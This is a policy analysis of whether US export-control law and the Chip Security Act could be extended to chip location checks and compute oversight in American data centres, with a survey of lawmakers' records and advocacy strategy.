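Congress would have to pass a new law before the Commerce Department could use location checks to oversee American data centres. The Chip Security Act builds on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives the government power over goods that leave the United States or are transferred abroad. That power has some domestic uses, mostly against smugglers, but gives officials little control over what an American company does with chips that stay in the country.

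### What counts as an export

The 2018 Act requires the President to control exports, reexports and in-country transfers, the same three events that trigger the Chip Security Act's location verification duty. Title 50 of the U.S. Code defines an export as a shipment out of the United States or the release of "technology or source code" to a foreign person inside the country. Reexports and in-country transfers both happen abroad, the latter "within the same foreign country".

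Suppose a server builder in California sells a server to a data centre in Virginia, which later sells it to another in Texas. Neither sale is an export, because the server stays in the United States. The second sale isn't an in-country transfer either, because that term covers only transfers within a foreign country. The location duty therefore never applies to this server.

The wording about foreign people inside the United States covers only source code and technology, meaning the information needed to develop, produce or use an item, so it is less useful to a domestic regulator than it looks. A Chinese engineer who receives confidential chip designs in California has received an export, but a Chinese company that rents time on a chip in Virginia normally has not, because it receives only the results of its own computing. The Act's definition of a foreign person also leaves out companies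 incorporated in the United States, so a Chinese firm's American subsidiary would not count as one.

Another clause lets the President control the activities of "United States persons", which includes anyone in the United States, but only for specific subjects such as nuclear explosive devices. Congress could add large AI training runs to those subjects. This would fit awkwardly with the rest of the Act, because the U.S. Code allows export controls only as far as necessary to protect national security from other countries' military potential or to further foreign policy. A rule against an American company training a dangerous model for American customers would not serve either purpose very well.

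### A chip used at home and resold abroad

An American cloud company might run an H100 in Texas for three years and then sell it to a broker, who ships it to Malaysia. The location duty doesn't cover the chip while it is in Texas, but the broker's shipment is an export. The broker needs a licence for it, and under the Chip Security Act would also have to make sure the chip had an approved mechanism. For delay-based verification, that could mean getting firmware from Nvidia that the cloud company had never installed.

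A dishonest broker would ship the chip, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would have no record of who had owned it. Under the U.S. Code, BIS can search a truck or ship for chips that are about to be exported illegally, but only if it has a reason to suspect that particular shipment.

Existing law may let Commerce track chips inside the United States. The U.S. Code allows the department to require measures for compliance with export controls, to obtain necessary information from Americans, and to require "identification of items subject to controls" where feasible. Commerce could argue that smugglers buy through American addresses, so it needs to know which chips sold domestically are still in the country. That argument would support a register of serial numbers fairly well. It would be weaker for regular location checks on every chip in American data centres, and it would hardly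 support measuring training runs, because the purpose would no longer be to stop illegal exports.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

A Chinese company that rents an American data centre can use restricted chips without anyone exporting them. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise that providing computing power was not subject to export rules, even when the chips were abroad, because the provider sends the customer no commodity, software or technology.

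The new rule changes this for data centres abroad. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the centre gives, or will give, more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. A company also counts if its ultimate parent is based in one of those places, so a Chinese firm can't avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary elsewhere. BIS (2026) announced the rule on 15 November and, according to Morrison Foerster, filed it for public inspection on the 16th and published it on the 19th, when it took effect, so accounts of it give different dates.

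The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of a chip's computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s or 334 of the newer B200s would exceed it. At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, 758 H100s would perform about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, about a fortieth of the 10²⁶ reporting threshold in President Biden's order. The rule therefore applies to Chinese customers far smaller than the American developers that the order covered.

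A company exporting servers to a data centre must also obtain the results of the data centre's checks on its own customers, including whether anyone in an embargoed country owns or controls those customers. If the data centre won't provide the results, BIS presumes that the exporter knows about a prohibited use, and the exporter must resolve the doubt before shipping. According to Holland & Knight, the rule can also apply when a non-Chinese customer trains a model for a Chinese company.

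None of this applies to data centres in the United States. The rule covers "any destination worldwide", meaning anywhere a chip goes after leaving the country. National Law Review notes that the rule refers to a "foreign data center" and that chips installed in the United States "have not been exported". WilmerHale likewise describes the licence requirement as covering shipments "to any foreign country".

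BIS could not easily extend the rule to the United States, because its treatment of installed chips depends on their being abroad. If a data centre in Johor takes on a large Chinese tenant next year, BIS treats the new use of its chips as an in-country transfer, which requires a licence even if the operator had no part in importing them. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that chips already installed abroad can therefore come under the rule later. The same change at a data centre in Virginia would not be an in-country transfer, because the 2018 Act's definition covers only changes in a foreign country.

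Even the foreign rule may exceed what the law allows. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has authority for all of it, partly because the bureau had asked Congress to pass a Remote Access Security Act that would have supplied such authority. Congress has not passed the act. Lawmakers described it as restricting foreign adversaries' access to AI chips through cloud services, without limiting this to chips abroad, so such a law might also cover Chinese customers renting chips in Virginia. It would still not cover American companies using American chips.

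BIS interprets its powers broadly. It claims that suppliers have needed a licence since 2023 to supply a foreign data centre where a Chinese company uses more than half the computing power, although many companies had read the older rule more narrowly. BIS still leaves out American data centres, probably because the word "foreign" in the statute gives it little choice.

The rule may push a Chinese company out of a rented cluster in Malaysia, but it does not stop the company from renting a similar one in Virginia. The rule also removed the Biden administration's specific control on exporting the weights of advanced models (the numbers a model learns in training), so the company could take its finished model home without facing that control. Other restrictions might still block a particular customer.

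### The AI Overwatch Act

Eastland reports that the AI Overwatch Act, another of the three bills cleared for the defence package, aims to stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Lau and colleagues say the updated version would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. The two accounts may describe different drafts, and congressional leaders had not released the final text by 4 December.

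The bill would also restrict remote access to chips. Eastland describes these provisions as aimed at Chinese AI firms that use chips "in overseas datacenters", which would again exclude American data centres. Lau and colleagues mention a ban on remote access but do not say where the chips would have to be. Eastland's account is more specific and probably the better guide, but only the final text can settle this. On either account, the restrictions target Chinese access, and the bill would give the government no power over an American company that trained its own model in the United States.

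### Foster's operating licences

Bill Foster's first proposal to stop unlicensed chips from starting up was about export licences. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (5 May 2025) reported that his bill would give the Commerce Department six months to write the rules and would require chips to be "properly licensed under export controls".

The House bill appeared ten days later without the startup restriction. The closest provision was a study of ways to modify illegally acquired chips, which later drafts dropped. Foster had told Reuters that it was time to start discussing with chipmakers how they would implement both ideas, but the startup restriction was technically harder. In the same article, the leaders of the House committee on China endorsed location tracking but not startup licences. This probably explains why the sponsors went ahead with tracking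 alone, though none of them has given a reason.

In November 2026, Infobae reported that Foster had returned to the idea and promised a licensing bill for 2027. He has not published the bill's text, and it is unknown whether the bill would cover chips used in the United States.

His earlier plan seems aimed at foreign use, since a chip that stays in the United States needs no export licence. But the 2026 description mentions licences to operate a processor, which could apply anywhere.

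A scheme aimed only at smuggling might still need to include domestic chips. If Nvidia sold Americans a version that started without a licence, smugglers would buy that version and ship it to China. Putting the check in every chip and giving American owners licences automatically would close this gap, but every advanced chip in the country would then need a licence that someone could withdraw. Foster's bill would have to specify who held that power and when they could refuse a licence. Even if officials approved every American application, a later Congress could use the same system to control domestic computing without changing the hardware.

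### Proposals to regulate frontier models

Other members of Congress have proposed rules for the most advanced AI models that would apply inside the United States. A July bill would give the Department of Homeland Security power to stop a model (James, 2026, *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*). In September, senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a draft of another bill (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Lau and colleagues report that Lori Trahan, a House Democrat, was rewriting a third proposal, the FRONTIER Act, in November.

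| Proposal | What the government could do | What companies would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| July shutdown bill, for models costing $100 million or more to train | Order a company to slow a model or shut it down, with fines of up to $20 million a day | Obey the order |
| September Senate draft, for models with the most advanced capabilities | Block the release of a model it judges unsafe | Design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks |
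| FRONTIER Act, as Trahan was rewriting it | Receive more reports of safety incidents | Report incidents, and accept disclosure and audit rules when AI systems help to build new ones |

All three appear to place duties on companies rather than rely on a mechanism in the chip. A company could obey a shutdown order by stopping its own servers, so the "kill switches" in James's headline need not be hardware. The bill's threshold is a sum of money, which investigators could check in a developer's accounts. Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models, and the main dispute over the Senate draft is about who should run those tests.

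These proposals are tentative. Stan reports that no text of the Senate draft had appeared by mid-September, and Trahan's Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to her changes by the end of November. But they suggest that lawmakers can write rules for American developers without tracking chips. Location checks or signed measurements could later help show whether a company had obeyed. To enforce a shutdown order, for instance, the government would need to be able to tell that the model had stopped running everywhere.

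### What a domestic statute would have to settle

Export could not trigger a law covering chips that stay in the United States, so Congress would have to choose another trigger, such as a domestic sale or the operation of a large cluster. Operation seems the better choice, because domestic oversight is mainly about what a large group of chips computes. Congress could set the threshold using BIS's measure of processing performance. A 10²⁶-operation run completed in 90 days needs 32,000 H100s, which total about 507 million units on that measure, so a threshold near 500 million would cover the largest developers but exclude a university with a few hundred chips.

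Congress would then have to decide who would hold the information. BIS will already be collecting some of it about American companies abroad, because the November rule requires monthly reports listing the product, its processing performance, the quantity, the date and the parties involved. A domestic register could use almost the same form.

Records of what the chips computed are more sensitive and would be safer with the company, as long as inspectors could examine them there. The agency would then hold only the number of chips and perhaps the total computation. BIS has the most relevant experience, but it is overstretched and its job is export control. The powers in the July bill would go to Homeland Security. Klobuchar's demand for testing suggests a role for government AI experts, some of whom work in Commerce. If one agency handled the chips and another handled the models, the statute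 would also have to let them compare records.

A domestic law would need to protect trade secrets more than export law does. The 2018 Act keeps company information from the public unless the Commerce Secretary decides that releasing it is in the national interest. The chairman or senior minority member of a relevant congressional committee can also demand the information, and the committee may disclose confidential material if the full committee decides that secrecy is contrary to the national interest.

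Company information does become public this way. The licensing records that committee chairman Brian Mast released on 19 November 2026 showed that Commerce had approved 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. The public had good reason to know about sales to two companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. But rivals of an American developer could learn from similar figures how large a model it was preparing to train. A domestic statute could give a company notice and a chance to object before its figures are released, or let regulators publish industry totals instead.

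The 2018 Act also lets Commerce share information, case by case, with agencies that do not enforce export controls. For domestic records, Congress should probably be stricter and list the permitted uses. Companies would have less reason to understate their computing if they knew that a report to an AI regulator could not be used in an unrelated investigation.

Inspections also raise a constitutional question. BIS acknowledges in its regulations that its enforcement must comply with the Constitution, including the Fourth Amendment's requirement of a search warrant. It also lists exceptions that the courts recognise, such as consent and emergencies. An export licence can require the exporter to consent to later checks, but officials have no similar way to get a domestic buyer's consent in advance.

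Export law offers a reasonable model for obtaining records. The Commerce Department can issue a subpoena, and if the company refuses, a federal district court can order it to comply. A domestic law could use the same procedure for billing records and logs, and require a warrant to enter a building unless the owner agreed. Congress would also have to decide whether a chip's automatic reports counted as ordinary business reporting or as a search. The answer might depend on what the reports contained, since a daily message confirming that a chip was in Virginia reveals much less than a continuous record of its workload.

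Export law is a poor model for appeals because the 2018 Act exempts most of Commerce's decisions from the usual right to challenge an agency in court. ACUS, a federal body that studies how agencies work, described licensing decisions under an earlier export statute as "final and unreviewable" for the same reason. The 2018 Act also exempts most of Commerce's decisions from the usual requirements to consult the public before making a rule. This allowed the remote-access rule to take effect on the day BIS published it, although the public has until 19 January 2027 to comment.

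Congress may accept this for exports because export decisions affect foreign policy and often depend on secret intelligence. It would be much harder to justify when the government orders an American company to stop using machines it already owns. The September Senate draft would let a company challenge a blocked release in federal court, and a law about data centres would need a similar provision.

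Whether a company had to comply during its appeal would also matter. With penalties of $20 million a day, a company that ignored a shutdown order during a 60-day appeal could owe $1.2 billion if it lost. But if every order were suspended until the court ruled, a dangerous model could keep running for those 60 days. Congress could let emergency shutdown orders take effect at once, with a hearing within days, and suspend less urgent orders, such as one to install new metering hardware, until the court ruled.

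## Whether hawks' support depends on keeping the mechanism foreign-facing

Every version of the Chip Security Act has been foreign-facing, meaning its main duty applies only to chips sent to other countries or changing hands there. Neither chamber of Congress has voted on a version that would also cover American data centres, so there is no direct evidence of how China hawks would react to one. Indirect evidence suggests that hawks disagree about regulating AI at home, and that the Act leaves out American data centres mainly because its sponsors wrote it as an export-control bill.

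### Three hypotheses

Hawks might withdraw their support if the mechanism also applied to chips in the United States. Sponsors who felt this way would have good reason to promise colleagues that it never will, and to exclude those chips explicitly from the start. They would probably also oppose other federal rules for American AI companies.

Hawks may instead be divided, with some willing to accept domestic checks. In that case, some would probably support federal rules for AI developers while others fought them, and their positions would depend largely on how intrusive a rule was. Recording the serial numbers of chips in a Virginia data centre, for example, is much less intrusive than monitoring what the chips compute.

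The foreign scope may also come less from hawks' conditions than from legal convenience and industry pressure. Export law already gives the Commerce Department power over chips going abroad, so a bill based on it doesn't need a new legal basis. If so, the first draft would already have the foreign scope, and further limits would appear after the sponsors consulted industry. Hawks would also have said little about domestic use, because it wouldn't have come up.

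Even if the sponsors wrote the text as they did for legal convenience, that wouldn't show whether hawks would support a domestic version.

### Ten lawmakers' records

On 1 July 2025, in the broadest vote on domestic AI rules, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The moratorium would have used federal broadband money to discourage states from enforcing such laws. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, led the amendment that removed it.

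The vote to remove the moratorium does not separate senators who want federal oversight of AI from those who dislike it, because all six senators in the table below voted for removal. Even Ted Cruz of Texas, who had been the moratorium's main champion, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose. Senators could also vote for removal only to protect their state's laws, without wanting federal officials to inspect data centres. House members had no separate vote on the moratorium.

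Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, has gone much further. In September 2025 he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would bar developers from deploying the most advanced AI systems unless they took part in an Energy Department evaluation programme. Hawley is also a China hawk who had proposed cutting off AI trade with the country earlier that year, so at least one hawk wants federal officials to examine American models. But his evaluation bill puts the duty on developers and does not depend on tracking chips.

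Cruz's record is harder to interpret. By September 2026 he was negotiating the Senate draft that would let the government block the release of unsafe models. Stan reports that the draft would also override state AI laws. His positions in the two years are consistent if he mainly wants a single national rule and accepts some federal power to get Democrats to agree to it. He has said he is working on catastrophic biological or nuclear risks, but he cancelled a committee session on the subject before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety.

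Indiana Republican Jim Banks has concentrated on sales to China. In November 2026 he and Massachusetts Democrat Elizabeth Warren issued a joint statement urging Congress to pass "key bills like the AI Overwatch Act", which they said would cut off the ways China gets advanced chips, according to The Korea Times. His earlier Gain AI Act would have given American companies first claim on AI chips before Nvidia could sell them to China. At the December hearing he complained to Jensen Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists against it, Eastland reports. Banks is clearly willing to impose a rule on an American company over its objections, but the Gain AI Act would have helped American data centres get chips.

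| Lawmaker | Position on tracking exported chips | Record on domestic AI rules |
|---|---|---|
| Tom Cotton (Republican, Senate) | Sponsor of the Senate bill | Voted to remove the state-law moratorium; otherwise unknown |
| Bill Huizenga (Republican, House) | Lead sponsor of the House bill | Filed the June 2026 clause on chips in the United States; otherwise unknown |
| John Moolenaar (Republican, House) | Original sponsor of the House bill | Unknown |
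| Jim Banks (Republican, Senate) | Unknown on tracking itself; leads the AI Overwatch Act | Voted to remove the moratorium; otherwise unknown |
| Josh Hawley (Republican, Senate) | Unknown | Voted to remove the moratorium; introduced the evaluation bill with Blumenthal |
| Marsha Blackburn (Republican, Senate) | Unknown | Led the amendment that removed the moratorium |
| Ted Cruz (Republican, Senate) | Unknown | Championed the moratorium, then voted to remove it; negotiating a bill with power to block unsafe models |
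| Bill Foster (Democrat, House) | Lead Democratic sponsor of the House bill | Plans a 2027 bill on operating licences; unclear whether it would cover chips in the United States |
| Raja Krishnamoorthi (Democrat, House) | Original sponsor of the House bill | Unknown |
| Elizabeth Warren (Democrat, Senate) | Supports it; wants exported chips "tagged" | Voted to remove the moratorium; otherwise unknown |

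The table doesn't include a committed hawk with a clear record on both chip tracking and domestic AI rules, which would be the best test, and this limits what anyone can conclude. Cotton, Huizenga and Moolenaar have done the most for chip tracking, but little is known about their views on domestic AI rules. Hawley, Blackburn and Cruz have clearer records on domestic rules, but their positions on chip tracking are unknown. An "unknown" is not a sign of opposition.

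Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, is a partial example. He also cosponsors the House bill, so he supports both tracking chips abroad and some federal rules at home. According to Lau and colleagues, however, he has not accepted Lori Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act, which would override only state laws weaker than the federal one.

These records are evidence against the idea that hawks reject all federal oversight of American AI, and Hawley's alone shows that not every hawk does. The records are much weaker evidence of how hawks view chip tracking, because a lawmaker who wants experts to test a finished model may still object to a device that reports on the hardware.

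### How the exclusion of American chips entered the text

Huizenga's House bill of May 2025 already limited the location requirement to chips exported, reexported or transferred in a foreign country. The sponsors' choice of export law explains this limit better than industry pressure does. If chipmakers had shaped the draft, they would first have removed its 180-day compliance deadline and the study of workload verification that industry disliked.

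The sponsors' committee work also focused them on foreign threats. *Huizenga, Foster, Moolenaar, and Krishnamoorthi Introduce the Chip Security Act*, from Rep. Bill Huizenga's office, lists the House bill's eight original sponsors. They include the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, two other members of that committee, and the two leaders of the China committee. All except Foster worked on intelligence, China or foreign affairs. People with those jobs would naturally write a bill about smuggling, whatever they thought about overseeing domestic data centres.

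The explicit clause on chips in the United States was added after the July 2025 draft. That draft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), had four rules of construction, which are instructions on how to read a law. They concerned kill switches and cybersecurity, location hardware, companies that only fabricate chips, and products not marketed for AI data centres. By June 2026 the amendment from the U.S. House of Representatives had six rules. The two additions preserved the government's other enforcement powers and said that nothing in the section directs Commerce to apply it to chips in the United States.

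Most of the items on that list respond to complaints from chipmakers or security specialists, which suggests the domestic clause was also meant to reassure someone. Huizenga credited industry feedback when the committee approved its text in March. But the Act's best-known industry critics had complained about foreign sales and hackers. They had not predicted domestic tracking. The clause may address a related worry, raised by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, that a mechanism built for exports would end up in chips sold to Americans.

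Another possible explanation for the clause is that members of the House Energy and Commerce Committee may have wanted an assurance that an export bill would not regulate American data centres. The July 2025 draft would have sent the Commerce Department's reports to the Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs committees. The June 2026 amendment added Energy and Commerce, which handles much of domestic technology policy. This explanation is a guess, since the amendment does not give a reason for the clause.

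The clause does not forbid Commerce from covering American chips, as hawks would probably have wanted if they insisted on excluding them. But the mild wording is weak evidence of their views, because all six items share the opening phrase that nothing may be "construed to direct" Commerce to do certain things. The drafters may just have added another item to a convenient list.

The sponsors' published statements contain no promise of the kind the withdrawal hypothesis predicts. In *UNANIMOUS*, the press release from Rep. Bill Huizenga's office on the March vote, Huizenga talks about protecting exports, Brian Mast about the Chinese military, and Moolenaar about smuggling and American jobs. None of them mentions chips used in the United States. FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026) describes the bill in the same words as Huizenga's release, as a way "to detect and prevent smuggling to unauthorized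 countries and end-users".

Of the hawks' writing, Dorsey's article for the Heritage Foundation comes closest to setting a condition for support. She approves of the Act because it requires companies "only" to detect and report possible diversions, not to give up proprietary information or customers' data. That condition concerns how much a check reveals, so a domestic location check could meet it, but a record of everything an American company computes could not.

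The text's history therefore supports the view that its scope is foreign for legal convenience, and industry pressure is a plausible cause of the later clause. The absence of promises is only weak evidence against the withdrawal hypothesis, because sponsors have little reason to rule out something nobody has asked for. The June clause is the closest thing to a promise, and it came from a lead sponsor, so someone evidently thought the subject should be addressed.

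### What the 42–0 vote shows

The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Rehman quotes the bill as covering chips sent "to or within a foreign country", so members could vote for it whether they supported or opposed the same check on chips in the United States. All three hypotheses predict a lopsided vote for an export bill of this kind, so the result doesn't help to choose between them.

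This committee also approves such bills unanimously fairly often. In April, it approved a Huizenga bill on coordinating semiconductor supply chains by 44 to 0 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2026). At the same meeting, three members opposed a bill requiring a report on threats to the Baltic states, so unanimity is not automatic. But the Act's 42–0 vote is closer to the committee's normal behaviour than to a special endorsement of location verification.

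An earlier vote is better evidence of the hawks' independence. According to Roll Call (2026), the committee voted 42 to 2 in January 2026, with one member voting "present", for a bill requiring licences for certain chip exports, which the White House opposed. On the same day it voted 47 to 0 for a bill that only commissioned a report on China's AI capabilities. Nearly all the committee's Republicans were therefore willing to restrict an American company's sales against the wishes of a Republican president. This makes it less likely that they would reject a domestic measure just because the administration disliked it, although hawks can disagree with the president much more comfortably over sales to China.

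Testing the hypotheses would require a congressional vote on which they predict different outcomes, such as a vote on an amendment extending the ownership record to chips in the United States. If Cotton and Moolenaar supported the domestic record but opposed workload verification, that would suggest they objected to intrusion rather than to domestic use itself. If they opposed even a list of serial numbers, the withdrawal hypothesis would look much stronger.

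### Chinese tenants and stolen models

Hawks have their own reason to want oversight of American data centres. A Chinese company that cannot buy an advanced chip may be able to rent one in the United States, where the November 2026 remote-access rule does not apply. If it trains a model there, China gets much of the benefit that export controls are supposed to deny it. A location check would not detect this, because the chip never leaves the country.

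Cotton already accepts the first part of this argument. On 23 November he wrote that he had long warned the administration about China getting the best American chips by "both smuggling and remote access", according to Townhall's *Cotton on Nvidia-Megaspeed Scandal* (2026). His comment about remote access was not limited to chips abroad. But as a remedy he proposed passing the export-control bills, including his own, "one way or the other".

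In an October 2025 letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, published by his Senate office, Senator Tom Cotton suggested that American officials help Malaysia screen foreign investment and find out who really owns companies. Malaysia could then check its many new data-centre companies for Chinese Communist involvement. The letter does not suggest similar screening in the United States, although hidden Chinese ownership, if it is a danger in Johor, would seem to be one in Virginia too.

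This difference can reasonably be defended on the grounds that the American government has much more control over a data centre in Virginia than over one in Malaysia. The Virginia site is subject to American courts, investigators and sanctions, and the government can order it to stop serving a customer. But the defence works only if officials know who the customer is, and a Chinese company can rent through an American subsidiary or an intermediary.

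A hawk who took this problem seriously would want cloud providers to verify their customers, and would get little from location verification. The natural measure would be to extend the customer checks that exporters must now obtain from foreign data centres to American ones. Providers might then have to record how much computing each foreign-owned customer used. That would be a form of domestic compute oversight, though narrower than AI safety advocates want, because it would leave out American developers. It might still require the same billing records and audits as broader oversight, and officials could later use them for American customers if Congress agreed.

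The AI Overwatch Act does not seem to go this far. Eastland reports that the remote-access provisions Republican senator Dave McCormick backed concern overseas data centres.

The theft of model weights gives hawks another reason to look inside American facilities, because a thief gets the result of months of computing without needing the chips used for training. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Backs House Committee’s Passage of Export Control Legislation* lists the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act among the measures Moolenaar welcomed in April 2026. But the committee grouped it with export-control bills, including ones on chipmaking equipment and whistleblowers. Tracking a chip's location would not reveal this kind of theft, because the chip stays where it is while someone copies the model. Security standards for the companies that hold the weights would offer better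 protection, and hawks could support such a domestic rule without changing their aims.

A domestic location check would directly serve the hawks' purpose only in cases of theft or secret resale of the chips themselves. It could alert investigators when servers bought for an American address went missing. A hawk could accept this as export enforcement, even though the check applies to chips in the United States.

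No hawk in the table appears to have drawn any of these conclusions publicly, perhaps because they think American law already covers domestic data centres, or because they have focused on Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company. On 23 November Commerce put Megaspeed on the Entity List, which prevents American companies from selling it certain technologies without a licence. A similar scandal involving a Chinese tenant in Texas would show fairly quickly whether hawks object to domestic checks in principle.

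### What changes in January 2027

The November 2026 elections gave Democrats at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to Lau and colleagues. When the new Congress meets in January, Democrats will take over the committee chairmanships Republicans now hold, including Cruz's at Senate Commerce and Mast's at House Foreign Affairs, and will decide which AI bills get hearings.

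Supporters of a domestic law will still need Republican votes. House Democrats could lose 41 of their own votes and still have the 218 needed for a majority of the full chamber. In the Senate, ending debate on most bills takes 60 votes, so Democrats would need four Republicans even if they all voted together. If President Trump vetoed the bill and every member voted on the override, a united Democratic Party would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

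Given these numbers, a domestic law could pass the Senate with hawks divided, but it could hardly survive a veto if most of them opposed it. Four Republican senators is plausible if Hawley and Cruz, who have both worked on federal rules for advanced models, each bring one colleague. Eleven would require much broader support, probably including senators like Cotton and Banks.

Democrats may not be united either. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their own committees' powers. Chuck Schumer, re-elected as Senate Democratic leader on 1 December, has not said whether he supports a joint committee on AI. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. But people may worry about a data centre's electricity use or its effect on their town,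 so the poll is a poor guide to whether they want officials to monitor training runs.

AI safety incidents have given both parties another reason to act. A new House caucus on AI safety and innovation, chaired by two Democrats and a Texas Republican, plans to help Congress respond when AI systems malfunction or are compromised. It has more than two dozen members, about one in 17 House members. Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group, wants mandatory incident reporting and government power to halt the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks.

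Incidents that involve an American model and nobody in China don't fit the hawks' usual argument well. They may still persuade hawks who think mainly about national security, since a model that damages American networks is dangerous whoever built it. The bipartisan shutdown bill of July 2026 shows that some Republicans already accept this. James notes that the bill exempts incidents during red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Companies would therefore not be punished for looking for problems.

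All these proposals concern what a company's model does. An incident is therefore more likely to lead to reporting duties, testing or shutdown powers than to location checks on American chips. It could lead to workload verification if lawmakers decided they could not trust companies' own reports, but hawks who share Dorsey's concern for proprietary information would find that harder to support.

If the Chip Security Act becomes law through the defence bill in December, hawks can no longer withdraw their votes for it. They could still refuse to support a domestic bill, or stop pressing Commerce to carry out the act. That pressure matters because the June text leaves so much to the department. Hawks who feared that better export checks would spread to American data centres might, for example, accept a few audits in Malaysia as sufficient.

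### Whether advocates should state domestic aims openly

Some AI safety advocates want governments to verify computing inside the United States as well as abroad. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's public case for the Act does not discuss domestic verification. The Fund answers Nvidia's slogan against backdoors, kill switches and spyware with "Neither do we." Its silence on domestic verification doesn't prove that it is hiding a plan, because its page is about one bill and safety groups don't all share the same longer-term aims. But advocates who favour domestic oversight have to decide whether to say so while they work with hawks.

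One argument for keeping quiet about domestic oversight is that it would need a separate law, so a member of Congress can judge the Act without knowing what its supporters might propose next. Bringing up American data centres could lose votes over something the bill does not do. It would also help opponents who argue that tracking always spreads, and foreign competitors who want to advertise chips as free from American monitoring. Members of Congress often back the same bill for different reasons, and hawks don't explain all their further aims either.

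Secrecy would not work well, however, because researchers have published detailed proposals for operating licences and for measuring training runs, and the Act's critics have already found some of them. If advocates assured hawks in 2026 that tracking was only about smuggling and then proposed a domestic version in 2027, hawks would have good reason to feel misled. They might then distrust the advocates' other proposals, including ones unrelated to chips. Advocates may need hawks' support again soon, since a domestic law would need votes from at least four Republican senators.

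Openness would also produce better laws. If hawks knew that some of their allies wanted domestic oversight, they could ask for a ban on using the Act for that purpose, or for court review and limits on data in any later bill. Advocates would learn which hawks object to all domestic checks and which object only to intrusive ones. Neither side seems to know this yet.

Foster's case offers some evidence that a sponsor's licensing ambitions need not drive hawks away. The leaders of the China committee sponsored the tracking bill with him despite his public support for startup licences in May 2025. Congressional leaders cleared the Act for the defence bill a few weeks after news of his 2027 licensing plan came out in November 2026. The example is imperfect because his original plan concerned export licences, and he has not said whether the new one would cover American owners.

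Marketplace reports that Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI expects "policy concessions" in the bargaining over the chip bills. Advocates who have concealed an aim cannot bargain over it, for example by offering hawks a permanent exemption for workload data in return for a domestic register of serial numbers.

The case for openness is stronger, but openness doesn't require advocates to bring up American data centres whenever they discuss smuggling. They can say that they support the Act to stop diversion, that they also favour domestic oversight, and that Congress would have to vote on that separately. All of this is true, and it lets a hawk support the Act without supporting domestic oversight. Advocates should also avoid reassurances that go beyond the text, such as the claim that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches when it only declines to require them. A hawk who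 relied on that claim and later read the clause would have reason to doubt the advocates' other claims.
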